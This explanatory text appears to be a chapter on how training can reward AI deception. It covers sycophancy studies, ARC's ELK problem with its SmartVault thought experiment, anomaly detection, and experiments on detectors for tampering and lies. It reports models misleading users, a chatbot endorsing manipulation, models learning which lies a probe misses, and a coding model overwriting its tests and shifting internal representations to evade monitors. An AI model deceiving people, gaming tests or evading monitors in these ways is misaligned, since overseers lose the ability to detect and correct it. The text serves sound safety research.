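There is good evidence that real people reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) says the version of the study in *Science* covers 2,405 people. On one exploratory measure, talking to the sycophantic model reduced the share who apologized or admitted fault from 75% to 50%.

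The same research shows why it helps to ask judges who have no stake in the answer. Lee describes about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Most commenters on each story said the writer had, but the AI models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. A developer who collected ratings from the writers would probably reward these replies, and could avoid that by asking the commenters instead.

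### Selected for misleading people, or trying to

Like the robot hand, a model can learn to mislead people just because misleading behaviour scored well. It would intend to mislead them only if it produced the false belief because of what the belief achieves, and would stop if the belief no longer achieved it.

By this standard, the reading experiment looks like selection. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training, the resulting models each gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. Such a model settles on a letter and writes a persuasive case for it, and can hardly be working out the right answer and then concealing it.

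The therapy chatbot is harder to classify, because it gave different advice to two users who differed only in how they described themselves. Either strategy or a simple learned rule, such as encouraging people who sound dependent, could explain the difference. To look for further evidence, Williams and colleagues let the model reason in a private scratchpad before it replied. There, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. It often endorsed manipulating or deceiving users for their supposed benefit, and in rare cases it stated a harmful motive outright. Training never used the scratchpad, so these justifications developed without direct reward.

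Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who find reasons for what they already want to do. They don't treat it as proof of intent, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be the process that produced its answer. A more direct test would be to tell the booking model that the user can see the tool's error message. If it then stopped claiming success, its lie would depend on the user being fooled, whereas if it continued, the lie would look more like a habit.

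A model may also be indifferent to the truth, as the shopping adviser seemed to be. In a test on political topics, Liang and colleagues found that RLHF increased vague qualifiers by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, neither of which has to contain a false statement.

A model can intend to deceive only if it represents the truth in some form, and a lie detector can work only if such a representation exists. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) examined whether models that give way when a user challenges them were competent on the question before the challenge. Llama's failures came mainly from gaps in its competence, Qwen's were mainly true sycophancy, and GPT's were a mixture of the two, so the same rate of agreement can have different causes in different models. The test used multiple-choice questions, and the open models in it were small.

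Agreement may have more than one source within a single model. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* reports on work presented in October 2026 by four researchers who found separate internal representations for flattery, agreement meant to please and well-founded agreement. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each without much effect on the others. This suggests that a developer could reduce agreement meant to please without making a model contradict people who are right.

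### Measurements on newer models

Most recent measurements concern sycophancy, which is easier to test than the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found, and they don't show it steadily declining. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for version 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0. The rise was small by statistical convention and concentrated in certain categories, and the scores for 2.0 and 3.0 didn't differ significantly.

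Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study that retested known faults of language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three faults had become worse, including the tendency to agree with users. This may be because developers can check references automatically but still depend on people's approval to judge advice, though the report doesn't test that explanation.

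The result also depends on what people ask. Researchers in Würzburg wrote 192 questions in which someone describes his own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks whether it is acceptable. БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* reports that chatbots objected in nine cases out of ten and failed mostly in morally grey areas, such as white lies to a partner. The models were at least a year old, and each test was a single exchange. According to the same report, even Google's newest Gemini model falls short of the company's own target for sycophancy.

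Researchers searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could seriously undermine a person's own judgement, for example by confirming false beliefs or making personal decisions for them. Anthropic puts the rate of severe cases between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. These are potential harms, since the researchers saw the conversations but seldom the consequences.

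The Decoder reports that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm, but that the pattern reversed when there were signs that users had acted on what Claude told them. The underlying paper, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), also found that conversations with this potential became more common over time in the data that came with user feedback. The researchers don't know why. The models may have changed, or people may have begun to bring them more personal questions.

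## A vault with hacked cameras

Lang and Forré's correction for evaluators' beliefs works only if developers can extract information that a neural network represents but the evaluator missed. This problem is often called ELK, after *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the report in which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named it. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep future AI systems in line with human interests.

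### The predictor and the reporter

The report imagines the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault because it has too many sensors and anti-robbery devices for its owners to operate themselves. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a neural network that takes in recent camera footage and a possible plan, and predicts the footage that would follow if the vault carried out the plan. People watch these predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for the plan that this model scores highest.

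The people judge a forecast of the results, so they get much of the benefit of hindsight without waiting. But they see only what the camera would show. A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens looks as good to them as a plan that stops the robber.

Unlike the human evaluators, the predictor may detect the tampering. Once a screen covers the lens, the footage no longer depends on what happens in the room, so the predictor has to account for the screen to forecast the footage accurately. Its internal calculations must therefore reflect the tampering in some way, even if the video shows no sign of it.

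To get at this information, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on situations they fully understand, such as a vault run by a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope it will also answer truthfully in situations they don't understand. Evaluators could then reject any plan for which the answer was no, without working out how the theft happened.

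### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Training might produce a *direct translator*, which puts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator would find the points the diamond occupies and check which description fits.

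Training might instead produce a *human simulator*, a reporter that takes only the footage and the plan from the predictor and computes what a person would conclude from seeing them.

| What happens | The person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A robber carries it off in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber covers the lens with a crooked photograph and takes it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
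| A robber covers the lens with a perfect fake and takes it | Safe | Gone | Safe |

In the first three rows, the person is right and both reporters give the same answer she does. Their answers differ only when the tampering fools her. If the training data contains no such cases, both reporters have the same loss, and the labels don't favor either one.

A reward model has the same ambiguity, because it is in effect a reporter that answers only how good an outcome is. If the model was trained on human labels, a high reward may mean "the diamond is safe" or "a person would say the diamond is safe". In the notation of the installation example, the first corresponds to the true return $G$ and the second to $G_{\text{obs}}$.

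The two rewards can agree throughout training and still favour different plans later. Suppose, for illustration, that fighting off a skilled robber works 90% of the time, and that playing old footage convinces people 99% of the time but lets the robber take the diamond. The first reward gives fighting 0.90 and the old footage 0. The second gives the old footage 0.99, so a search using the second reward chooses the old footage.

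A reward trained only on human labels can therefore register that people were misled, but nothing in the labels ensures that it will.

### Why wrong labels favour the human simulator

Real training data will include cases where tampering fooled the labeller. The human simulator predicts these labels correctly, and the direct translator gets them wrong.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 labels are wrong for this reason, and each reporter gives a probability of 99% to its own answer. Under the logarithmic loss used for comparisons, each label that matches the reporter's answer adds 0.01 to its loss, and each mismatch adds 4.6. The direct translator's total loss is therefore about 92 higher than the human simulator's. Collecting more labels of the same quality widens this gap in proportion, so with a million labels it is a hundred times as large.

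Mistakes have this effect only if they are predictable. When a labeller presses the wrong key at random, neither reporter can predict the mistake, so it penalizes both equally.

Christiano and colleagues note that some researchers see data errors as the core of the problem. They are more hopeful, because if something else about the training favours the direct translator, a few errors won't reverse that. The acceptable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, but a reporter that needs a billion examples would require an error rate of around one in a billion.

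They also suggest ways to get closer to that. Training could penalize only answers that people confidently judge to be worse than an alternative. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and developers could recheck the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter.

### Labels corrected in hindsight

Waiting for more evidence would correct some of the labels. For example, if a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen and the screen rips the next day, the person changes her label from "safe" to "gone". A reporter that simulates her first impression then no longer fits the data.

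But a reporter that predicts what she will eventually conclude fits the data perfectly. It recognizes tampering that people will later discover. It answers "gone" if the screen will rip and "safe" if it won't, so a system that uses it as a reward will look for screens that won't rip. As in the shopping section's calculation, hindsight corrects only the fakes that someone discovers. The others stay in the data with the wrong label and count as evidence for the human simulator.

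The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a more general version of this idea, with a series of evaluators $H(1), H(2), \dots$, each more careful than the last, whose judgements eventually converge on the truth. Developers train a model on the judgements of the first $N$ evaluators and hope that it extrapolates to the truth, but it might instead learn to predict $H(M)$ for some $M$ slightly larger than $N$. For example, if the evaluators differ in how long they wait, a model trained on judgements made after a day, a week and a month might learn to predict the judgement after a year. It would then rate highly any trick that lasts a year.

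Telling the model which evaluator produced each label would stop it from settling on a single $H(M)$. But developers would then have to ask for the judgement of an evaluator who could never have produced a label, and the model may respond unpredictably.

Better labels can also come from an operator who stages the tampering herself. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that people could find if they looked. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. The operator knows about the tampering, so her label is correct, and a reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer.

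A reporter that simulates a more thorough person, one who checks all hundred flaws, would still fit the training data. It would miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands, but it would catch the tricks that people could devise themselves, which is a considerable improvement.

### Extra sensors for the evaluator

If one camera isn't enough, the owners could install others and keep their readings out of the predictor's training, so that only the evaluator sees them. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* objects that the human simulator can adapt. The AI may notice the additional sensors or infer from people's past behaviour where they are likely to be. The simulator can then predict all the readings and work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If it isn't sure whether a sensor exists, it can assume the sensor does.

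A variation is to train a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, then show the evaluator predicted readings for many sensors that nobody has built. But all the training examples come from real sensors, so the predictions for imaginary ones may not make sense. And if the AI would have found and altered any sensor in the room, then the altered reading is arguably the correct prediction.

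People could also investigate afterwards, perhaps with an experiment designed by another AI, such as X-raying the pedestal. But the experiment could itself create signs of tampering where there had been none. The owners might try to allow for this by measuring how quickly an experiment produces something suspicious, on the theory that exposing an existing trick takes less work than staging a new one.

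The centre's counterexample is a trick that takes $10N + 100$ steps to set up and $N$ steps to expose. With $N = 10$, the AI spends 200 steps setting it up and an experiment can expose it in 10. With $N = 200$, setting it up takes 2,100 steps and exposing it takes 200. Someone could stage a simple trick in an untouched room in little more than 100 steps, so by this measure the room with the most elaborate tampering looks safer than the untouched one.

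A human guard who visits the vault is a kind of sensor too. Christiano and colleagues worry about an AI capable enough to incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself. They still recommend using many independent sensors, but they don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI learns to defeat them.

### Penalties on complexity and computation

Training could instead favour the direct translator by penalizing complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator only has to translate the predictor's terms into ours.

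The problem is that the translator's dictionary grows with the predictor, while the simulator's model of people doesn't. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between "alive" and "dead" by simple rules. People in the example see only how many cells are alive in each large block. They think of patterns of cells as objects that drift, flicker or stay put. The translator has to store every pattern cell by cell, while the simulator has to store only how people expect the objects to behave.

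As an illustration, if those expectations take 10,000 numbers to describe and there are 50 kinds of object, the simulator becomes simpler once the patterns average more than 200 cells. The simulator may have a further advantage in practice, because a predictor that forecasts footage of people already needs a model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse.

Penalizing computation looks more promising. The predictor has already inferred what is going on, so the translator can look up the result, while the simulator must work out from the video what a human would conclude. But in a huge predictor even a lookup can take a lot of computation, and simulating a person may take little if the training cases are easy for people. Harder cases would help only if the translator could solve them and the simulator couldn't do so with little computation. Both might fail on an encrypted message,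 for example. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than their others and leave open whether a clever choice of training cases could get around it.

A related penalty applies when the reporter uses results that the predictor computes late. A theft happens before any evidence of it reaches the camera, so the predictor should be able to compute the truth before the person's opinion. This can fail if a careful robber first rigs the cameras to show an undisturbed diamond and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once he has rigged them, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that he will take it. To avoid the penalty, the reporter can answer "safe" at that point, based on what people will believe.

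### Answers that depend on the predictor's state

The footage can be identical in two situations, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers because the predictor's internal state differs. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers change with that state.

The Alignment Research Center points out that a reporter can earn this reward by guessing. If a person watching the footage would estimate a 5% chance of a hidden theft, the reporter can answer "gone" in 5% of such cases, using an arbitrary detail of the predictor's state to choose which ones. Its answers then vary with the state and look plausible overall, but they are unrelated to the actual thefts.

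This proposal was one of 197 submitted to the centre's contest in early 2022, which paid out $274,000. A common refinement was to reward answers only if they help another AI, such as one that has to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Arbitrary guesses should be much less useful for that. However, the reporter could encode information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Farquhar and colleagues' loan model did something similar when it conveyed nationality through the tone of a summary. Restricting the wording and requiring consistent answers makes such codes harder to use. The centre gave prizes to some proposals of this kind because defeating them took more pessimistic assumptions.

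Another prize-winning idea starts from a robber who puts up his fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of video. The same thing happens to the diamond each time, but the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe" once the screen goes up too fast to see. Training could penalize such jumps between situations that the predictor represents in similar ways. But very different situations can also have similar representations. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, for example, the representations might differ only by the word "not".

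### What a counterexample proves

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for any possible situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. For instance, most of their counterexamples assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, although they expect real networks to be much messier.

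They chose this standard because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another. The standard also lets them reject an idea on paper faster than they could test it. But a counterexample shows only that failure is possible. The centre says this explicitly about its counterexamples to extra sensors, and does not estimate their probability.

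The simplest approach is to train a reporter on easy cases, and Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that such a reporter will also answer hard ones truthfully. The predictor already has to understand the situation to forecast the video, so the reporter may most naturally answer questions by putting that understanding into words. The argument seems strongest when the predictor's concepts resemble ours, because translating them is then easy and simulating a person is extra work.

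In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. By the end of 2022, the centre thought existing models didn't pose hard cases of the problem.

For practical use, the report recommends training many reporters with different data and penalties, and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. One direct translator is then enough to block a plan that involves tampering, even if the other reporters miss it. If each of ten reporters had an independent 30% chance of being a direct translator, there would be at least one about 97% of the time. The chances wouldn't really be independent, though, because whatever makes the human simulator easier to learn probably affects all the reporters.

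### Does the diamond look safe for the usual reason?

The centre later turned to a method that doesn't require translating the predictor's concepts at all. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to ask whether the diamond appears safe for the normal reason. The method has three steps:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and nobody has tampered with anything.
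2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal workings, of why it forecasts a steady image of the diamond in these cases.
3. For a new plan whose forecast also shows the diamond, check whether the same explanation applies.

Normally the image of the diamond stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because he copied the diamond's appearance. Checking only the video would reveal nothing odd, but the predictor's forecast now depends on a different part of its calculation.

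In practice there will be many normal reasons, and a little tampering may slip into the training cases. Let $p_k$ be the share of these cases that reason $k$ accounts for, and let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the share due to bad reasons. A set of reasons $S$ is *plausibly good* if it covers nearly everything:

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_k p_k$$

The system trusts a new plan only if every plausibly good set explains why the diamond appears safe. In the illustration below, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5%, so the reasons a plausibly good set leaves out can add up to at most 0.5%.

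| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases | A new plan that relies on this |
|---|---:|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | Accepted |
| A lock stops the robber | 9.7% | Accepted |
| A dog scares the robber away | 0.2% | Flagged |
| The camera shows an old picture | 0.1% | Flagged |

The method flags the old picture even though nobody labelled it as tampering, but it also flags the dog, which is a good defence. False alarms become more serious when the AI invents a new way to stop robbers, because if the training cases include no attempted robberies, even an excellent defence is as abnormal as a hacked camera.

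A second sensor might help to distinguish a new defence from a robber's deception. Suppose the diamond also rests on a pressure plate. In training, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. They still agree for that reason when a new defence keeps the diamond in place, but when a robber fakes both signals, they agree because of his plan. The system could therefore accept a new defence as long as the diamond's safety still explained the agreement. The centre considered this plausible but postponed it, because the details depend on what counts as an explanation.

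That is the main gap in the approach. A proof would be unrealistic for a large neural network, and observing that the predictor usually behaves in a certain way doesn't explain why. The centre has been looking for something in between, a *heuristic argument* that shows how a network's structure leads to its behaviour without proving it. Even with a definition, finding such explanations automatically might be infeasible.

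### The centre's research in 2026

By 2026, anomaly detection had become an optional part of the plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of work at the Alignment Research Center, describes it as "mostly on the back burner". According to this account, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher can't say how it would work.

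The centre now focuses on estimating how a network behaves by analysing its weights instead of running it on examples. This matters for rare failures. If a vault AI tampers with the cameras in one case out of a million, a test on 10,000 random cases has a 99% chance of missing the tampering. The centre aims to calculate the probability of such failures from the network's structure, then train it to reduce that probability. Researchers would also monitor training and record each new structure as it forms, because a finished network could be too scrambled to analyse.

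The guiding conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for any type of network with random weights, some method of this kind does at least as well on average as testing on samples. The centre has a method that is more efficient than sampling for one simple type of such network. Trained networks are harder because their weights aren't random. The researcher says the centre doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find and use the structure that training creates.

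The plan also needs a definition of good behaviour to train towards, which the researcher considers its most neglected part. The definition would have to reward an AI for making the world better, as the user would eventually judge it, but not for influencing that judgement. The researcher calls this distinction "a real technical problem" and thinks that anomaly detection, if it worked, might help.

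The longer-term goal hasn't changed much. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director plans to develop ways to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and use them to detect and correct misalignment. The director calls this "an ambitious bet".

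## Tests of detectors for tampering and lies

While the Alignment Research Center looked for a method that would work in every case, other researchers tested simpler detectors on existing language models. They chose tasks where they knew the truth and could withhold it from the detector, so they could count the detector's mistakes.

### Several measurements and one hidden outcome

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the diamond vault into short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond in a vault, and then a protector and a robber take a few actions. At the end, three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and something that prints as "Diamond". A robber can fake the hardness measurement by swapping the diamond for an equally hard rock, and other lines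 of code can fake the other two.

The detector has to distinguish *real positives*, where all three measurements indicate a diamond and it is there, from *fake positives*, where all three indicate a diamond but it is gone. It learns from two sets of programs. The *trusted* set has 5,000 simple programs, which stand for the situations people understand, and their measurements always match the truth. The *untrusted* set has 20,000 programs, 40% of them real positives and 10% fake positives. For the untrusted programs, the detector gets the measurements but not whether the diamond is there.

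As in the original vault, a direct translator and a human simulator would fit the trusted examples equally well.

Roger and colleagues began with a language model trained to predict the measurements, including the faked ones. Most of their methods add a *probe*, a small classifier that computes a score from the model's internal activations.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Trusted-set probe | Learns to predict the measurements on trusted programs, in the hope that it picks up the truth |
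| Probing for evidence of tampering | Learns to recognize untrusted programs whose measurements disagree, then treats positives that resemble them as fakes |
| Dirtiness probing | Learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes look stranger than real ones |
| Probing after concept erasure | Removes the information about whether all measurements are positive from the activations, then trains on trusted programs |
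| Exclusion fine-tuning | Retrains the whole model to predict whether all measurements are positive, but leaves out untrusted programs where they aren't |

The researchers tested the methods on the vault and three other datasets. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. For comparison, they also trained a probe on the true answers.

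| Dataset | Measurements | Hidden truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, printed description | The diamond is still there | Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The company reaches the target | Three methods beat the baselines but fell well short of the probe trained on the truth |
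| Rewritten texts | Whether the new text has each of three properties | Whether the original met the condition for adding all three | Probing for evidence of tampering did best, but fell well short |
| Computer programs | Test results | The program is correct | No method beat the simplest baselines |

Roger and colleagues write in one place that no method came close to the truth-trained probe on the diamond programs and in another that four did, so it is unclear how close the best methods came.

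They think tampering may be easier to detect than other hidden facts because failed attempts leave evidence. Suppose a robber has to fool three sensors, and each trick works 80% of the time, independently of the others. He fools all three 51% of the time and none of them less than 1% of the time. In the remaining 48% of attempts the sensors disagree, and a detector can learn from these what tampering looks like. (The numbers are illustrative.)

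The datasets of rewritten texts and computer programs lack this clue. When a program passes some tests and fails others, it usually just has a bug. The language model was also worse at predicting the measurements in these datasets, so it may have contained less information for a probe to find.

The clue could also disappear during training. A policy that loses reward whenever the sensors disagree will make fewer botched attempts at tampering, leaving few examples for a detector to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering to replace the missing examples. Their datasets were fixed, and no policy was trying to evade the detectors.

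### Models that know better than they answer

A probe can succeed only if the network represents the truth when its output is false. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he rejects 45 + 32 = 77, which Alice accepts, and accepts 45 + 32 = 87.

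They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models. They trained probes only on prompts with Alice and applied them to prompts with Bob. A probe can succeed on Alice prompts by detecting either what is true or what the model is about to say, but on Bob prompts the two can differ.

Probes on the network's middle layers mostly still tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful performance.

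In a harder test, the probes learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then faced the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The share of the gap recovered was therefore

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76$$

or 75% before rounding.

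Mallen and colleagues also tried a probing method that needs almost no labels. It searches the activations for a pattern that behaves like truth, in that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. The method recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This is disappointing because the appeal of such a method is that it can use questions nobody can answer.

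The researchers then built a simple version of the anomaly detection that the Alignment Research Center had proposed. The detector learned the normal pattern of probe scores from Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The change of name may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result, since detection was weaker on the three datasets where the models behaved much the same for both names.

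These results give some support to Lang and Forré's proposal for correcting evaluators' scores, which works only if a network represents what the evaluator missed. But the researchers created the quirks by modifying each model only lightly. When they retrained all of a model's weights instead, the best method recovered 69% of the gap on the hard test, compared with 76% for the same models after light modification.

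Another approach is to get the model to reveal what it knows. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word using only the model's inputs and outputs, and also by analysing its internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, so that no outside classifier has to interpret the model's activations.

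### A lie detector for the people who label

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) put a lie detector inside reward learning, where its mistakes affect what the model learns. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. The assistant has a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to minors. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

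The experiment simulates two kinds of labeller. Expensive reviewers recognize lies and reject them. Cheap labellers prefer the lies, much like the evaluators who approved of wrong answers that sounded right. The procedure has four steps:

1. Expensive reviewers label 5% of the examples, and a probe learns from their labels to recognize deceptive answers.
2. The probe checks all the other answers and sends the suspicious ones to an expensive reviewer.
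3. Cheap labellers judge the rest.
4. A model learns from the resulting preferences in the usual way.

Giving ordinary labellers a warning light for possible lies would have the same effect, if they rejected the lies it helped them find.

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, a lie that the probe detects gets −1, and an undetected lie gets 2. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, an undetected lie is then labelled as better than the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%, but their rewards imply 12%.) The policy with the highest reward is still to lie without being detected, so the procedure can produce an honest model only if training doesn't find that policy.

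They compared two training algorithms. DPO learns from the fixed pairs of answers, as it did for the shopping adviser. With GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to each question, a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The table shows three of the resulting models. Before this training, the model lied in about 22% of its answers, often because its instructions told it to.

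| Training algorithm | Lies caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies rose to more than 85% once the probe caught fewer than about 70% of them. A short calculation shows how surprising this is. If the probe catches a share $t$ of lies, the average lie earns

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

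Lying earns more on average than the 1 for a truthful answer only if the detection rate $t$ is below one third. A model that lied without regard to the probe should therefore have become honest at a detection rate of 40%. The GRPO models kept lying at much higher detection rates because they had learned which lies the probe misses. The probe used in their labelling missed nearly all the lies they told.

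DPO produced far fewer lies, and their number rose gradually as the detection rate fell. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to exploration. In GRPO, the model generates eight answers to each question and learns from their scores, so it can discover which lies the probe misses. DPO uses only one truthful and one deceptive answer to each question, neither written by the model being trained. The model can learn from these pairs that people often prefer lies, but it has little chance to learn how to lie in ways the probe misses.

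A high detection rate also leaves the reward model with few examples of undetected lies. Among 60,000 lies, a probe that catches 57% misses 25,800, while one that catches 95% misses 3,000. With so few examples, the reward model has trouble learning which kinds of lies the probe misses. When the researchers gave the reward model better information about the rewards, models trained with GRPO needed a higher detection rate to stay honest. A more accurate reward model therefore made the trained model less honest, because it also learned more accurately which lies the probe misses.

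The penalty for drifting from the starting point mattered too. Suppose an evasive lie is initially a million times less likely than the truth but earns 1 more unit of reward. Training to the optimum under such a penalty multiplies the odds of the lie by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's strength. At $\beta = 0.1$ this factor is about 22,000, and the model still tells the truth about 98% of the time, but at $\beta = 0.05$ it is about 485 million, and the model almost always lies.

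The experiment showed a similar pattern. With a detection rate of around 70%, models trained at $\beta$ below 0.05 gave undetected lies about 90% of the time. As the penalty weakened further, their answers became variations on one stilted formula. With a detection rate of around 90%, the penalty made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave warn that developers now train reasoning models with increasingly weak penalties, so a strong penalty may not be practical for the largest systems.

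### What a higher detection rate costs

A developer can catch more lies by lowering the score at which the probe flags an answer, but it then flags more honest answers too. The probe caught about 68% of lies when it flagged 0.1% of honest answers, and about 91% when it flagged 1%. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over 10% of honest answers, and an expensive reviewer had to read each one.

Half the answers in this dataset were lies, so reviewers had to read nearly half of all the answers, and the same number of random checks would also have removed the incentive to lie. The probe is more useful when lies are rare. Suppose 1% of answers are lies, and the probe catches 80% of them and flags 1% of honest answers. Reviewers would read about 1.8% of all answers. The same number of random checks would catch only about 1.8% of the lies.

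Cundy and Gleave also tried automatically rejecting every flagged answer without review. This saved a lot of labelling and produced mostly honest models at detection rates of 80 to 90%, but at higher rates the share of lies rose again. The probe was then flagging many honest answers, and rejecting them gave the reward model extra information about what triggers the probe. This preliminary result suggests that reviewing flagged answers both spares honest ones and limits what the reward model learns about the probe.

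### Why an accurate detector can fail in training

A detector that is accurate on fixed data can get worse during training because the model shifts towards lies that go undetected. Evaluators discover fewer faked successes over time for the same reason. The detector gets worse only if its misses follow a pattern. If it missed 5% of lies at random, the model couldn't learn which lies it would miss, and the detector would go on catching 95%.

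Wong and colleagues tested this difference on their coding model, which learned to overwrite the tests that scored it. They penalized answers that a monitor, either a probe or a larger language model, flagged as cheating. Most training runs still ended in cheating. They then made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

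The researchers estimate that, with the 90% monitor, cheating earned about 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The model couldn't raise the 0.8 by cheating differently, so honest work still earned more.

Real monitors had more weaknesses for the model to exploit. It learned to present cheating in ways that the language-model judge misread. To evade the probe, it first cheated in ways that the probe had misclassified from the start. Later its internal representations shifted, so that the probe rated the same text as less suspicious than if it had come from the original model. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause this shift, even though the model had no direct information about how the probe worked.

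This second kind of evasion couldn't have occurred in the lie-detector experiment, because Cundy and Gleave always applied their probe to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could affect the probe's output only by changing its wording. However, a detector applied to a frozen copy may miss information that only the trained model contains.

Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on examples of cheating from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, the model neither cheated nor shifted its representations. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the representations shifted about as much as with the ordinary probe. A low rate of cheating therefore doesn't prove that the monitor still works.

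Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better but made evasion more likely. Including easier problems reduced cheating with or without a monitor. This fits the earlier calculation that faking success becomes less attractive as honest attempts succeed more often. The researchers used these findings to design better interventions for two other tasks, medical chat and writing biographies, and some of these interventions reduced cheating to its level before training.

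Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a detector out of training so that it can provide a further check. Even the probe they used in training could have helped afterward. Many of the deceptive model's answers scored just below the alarm threshold but well above typical honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

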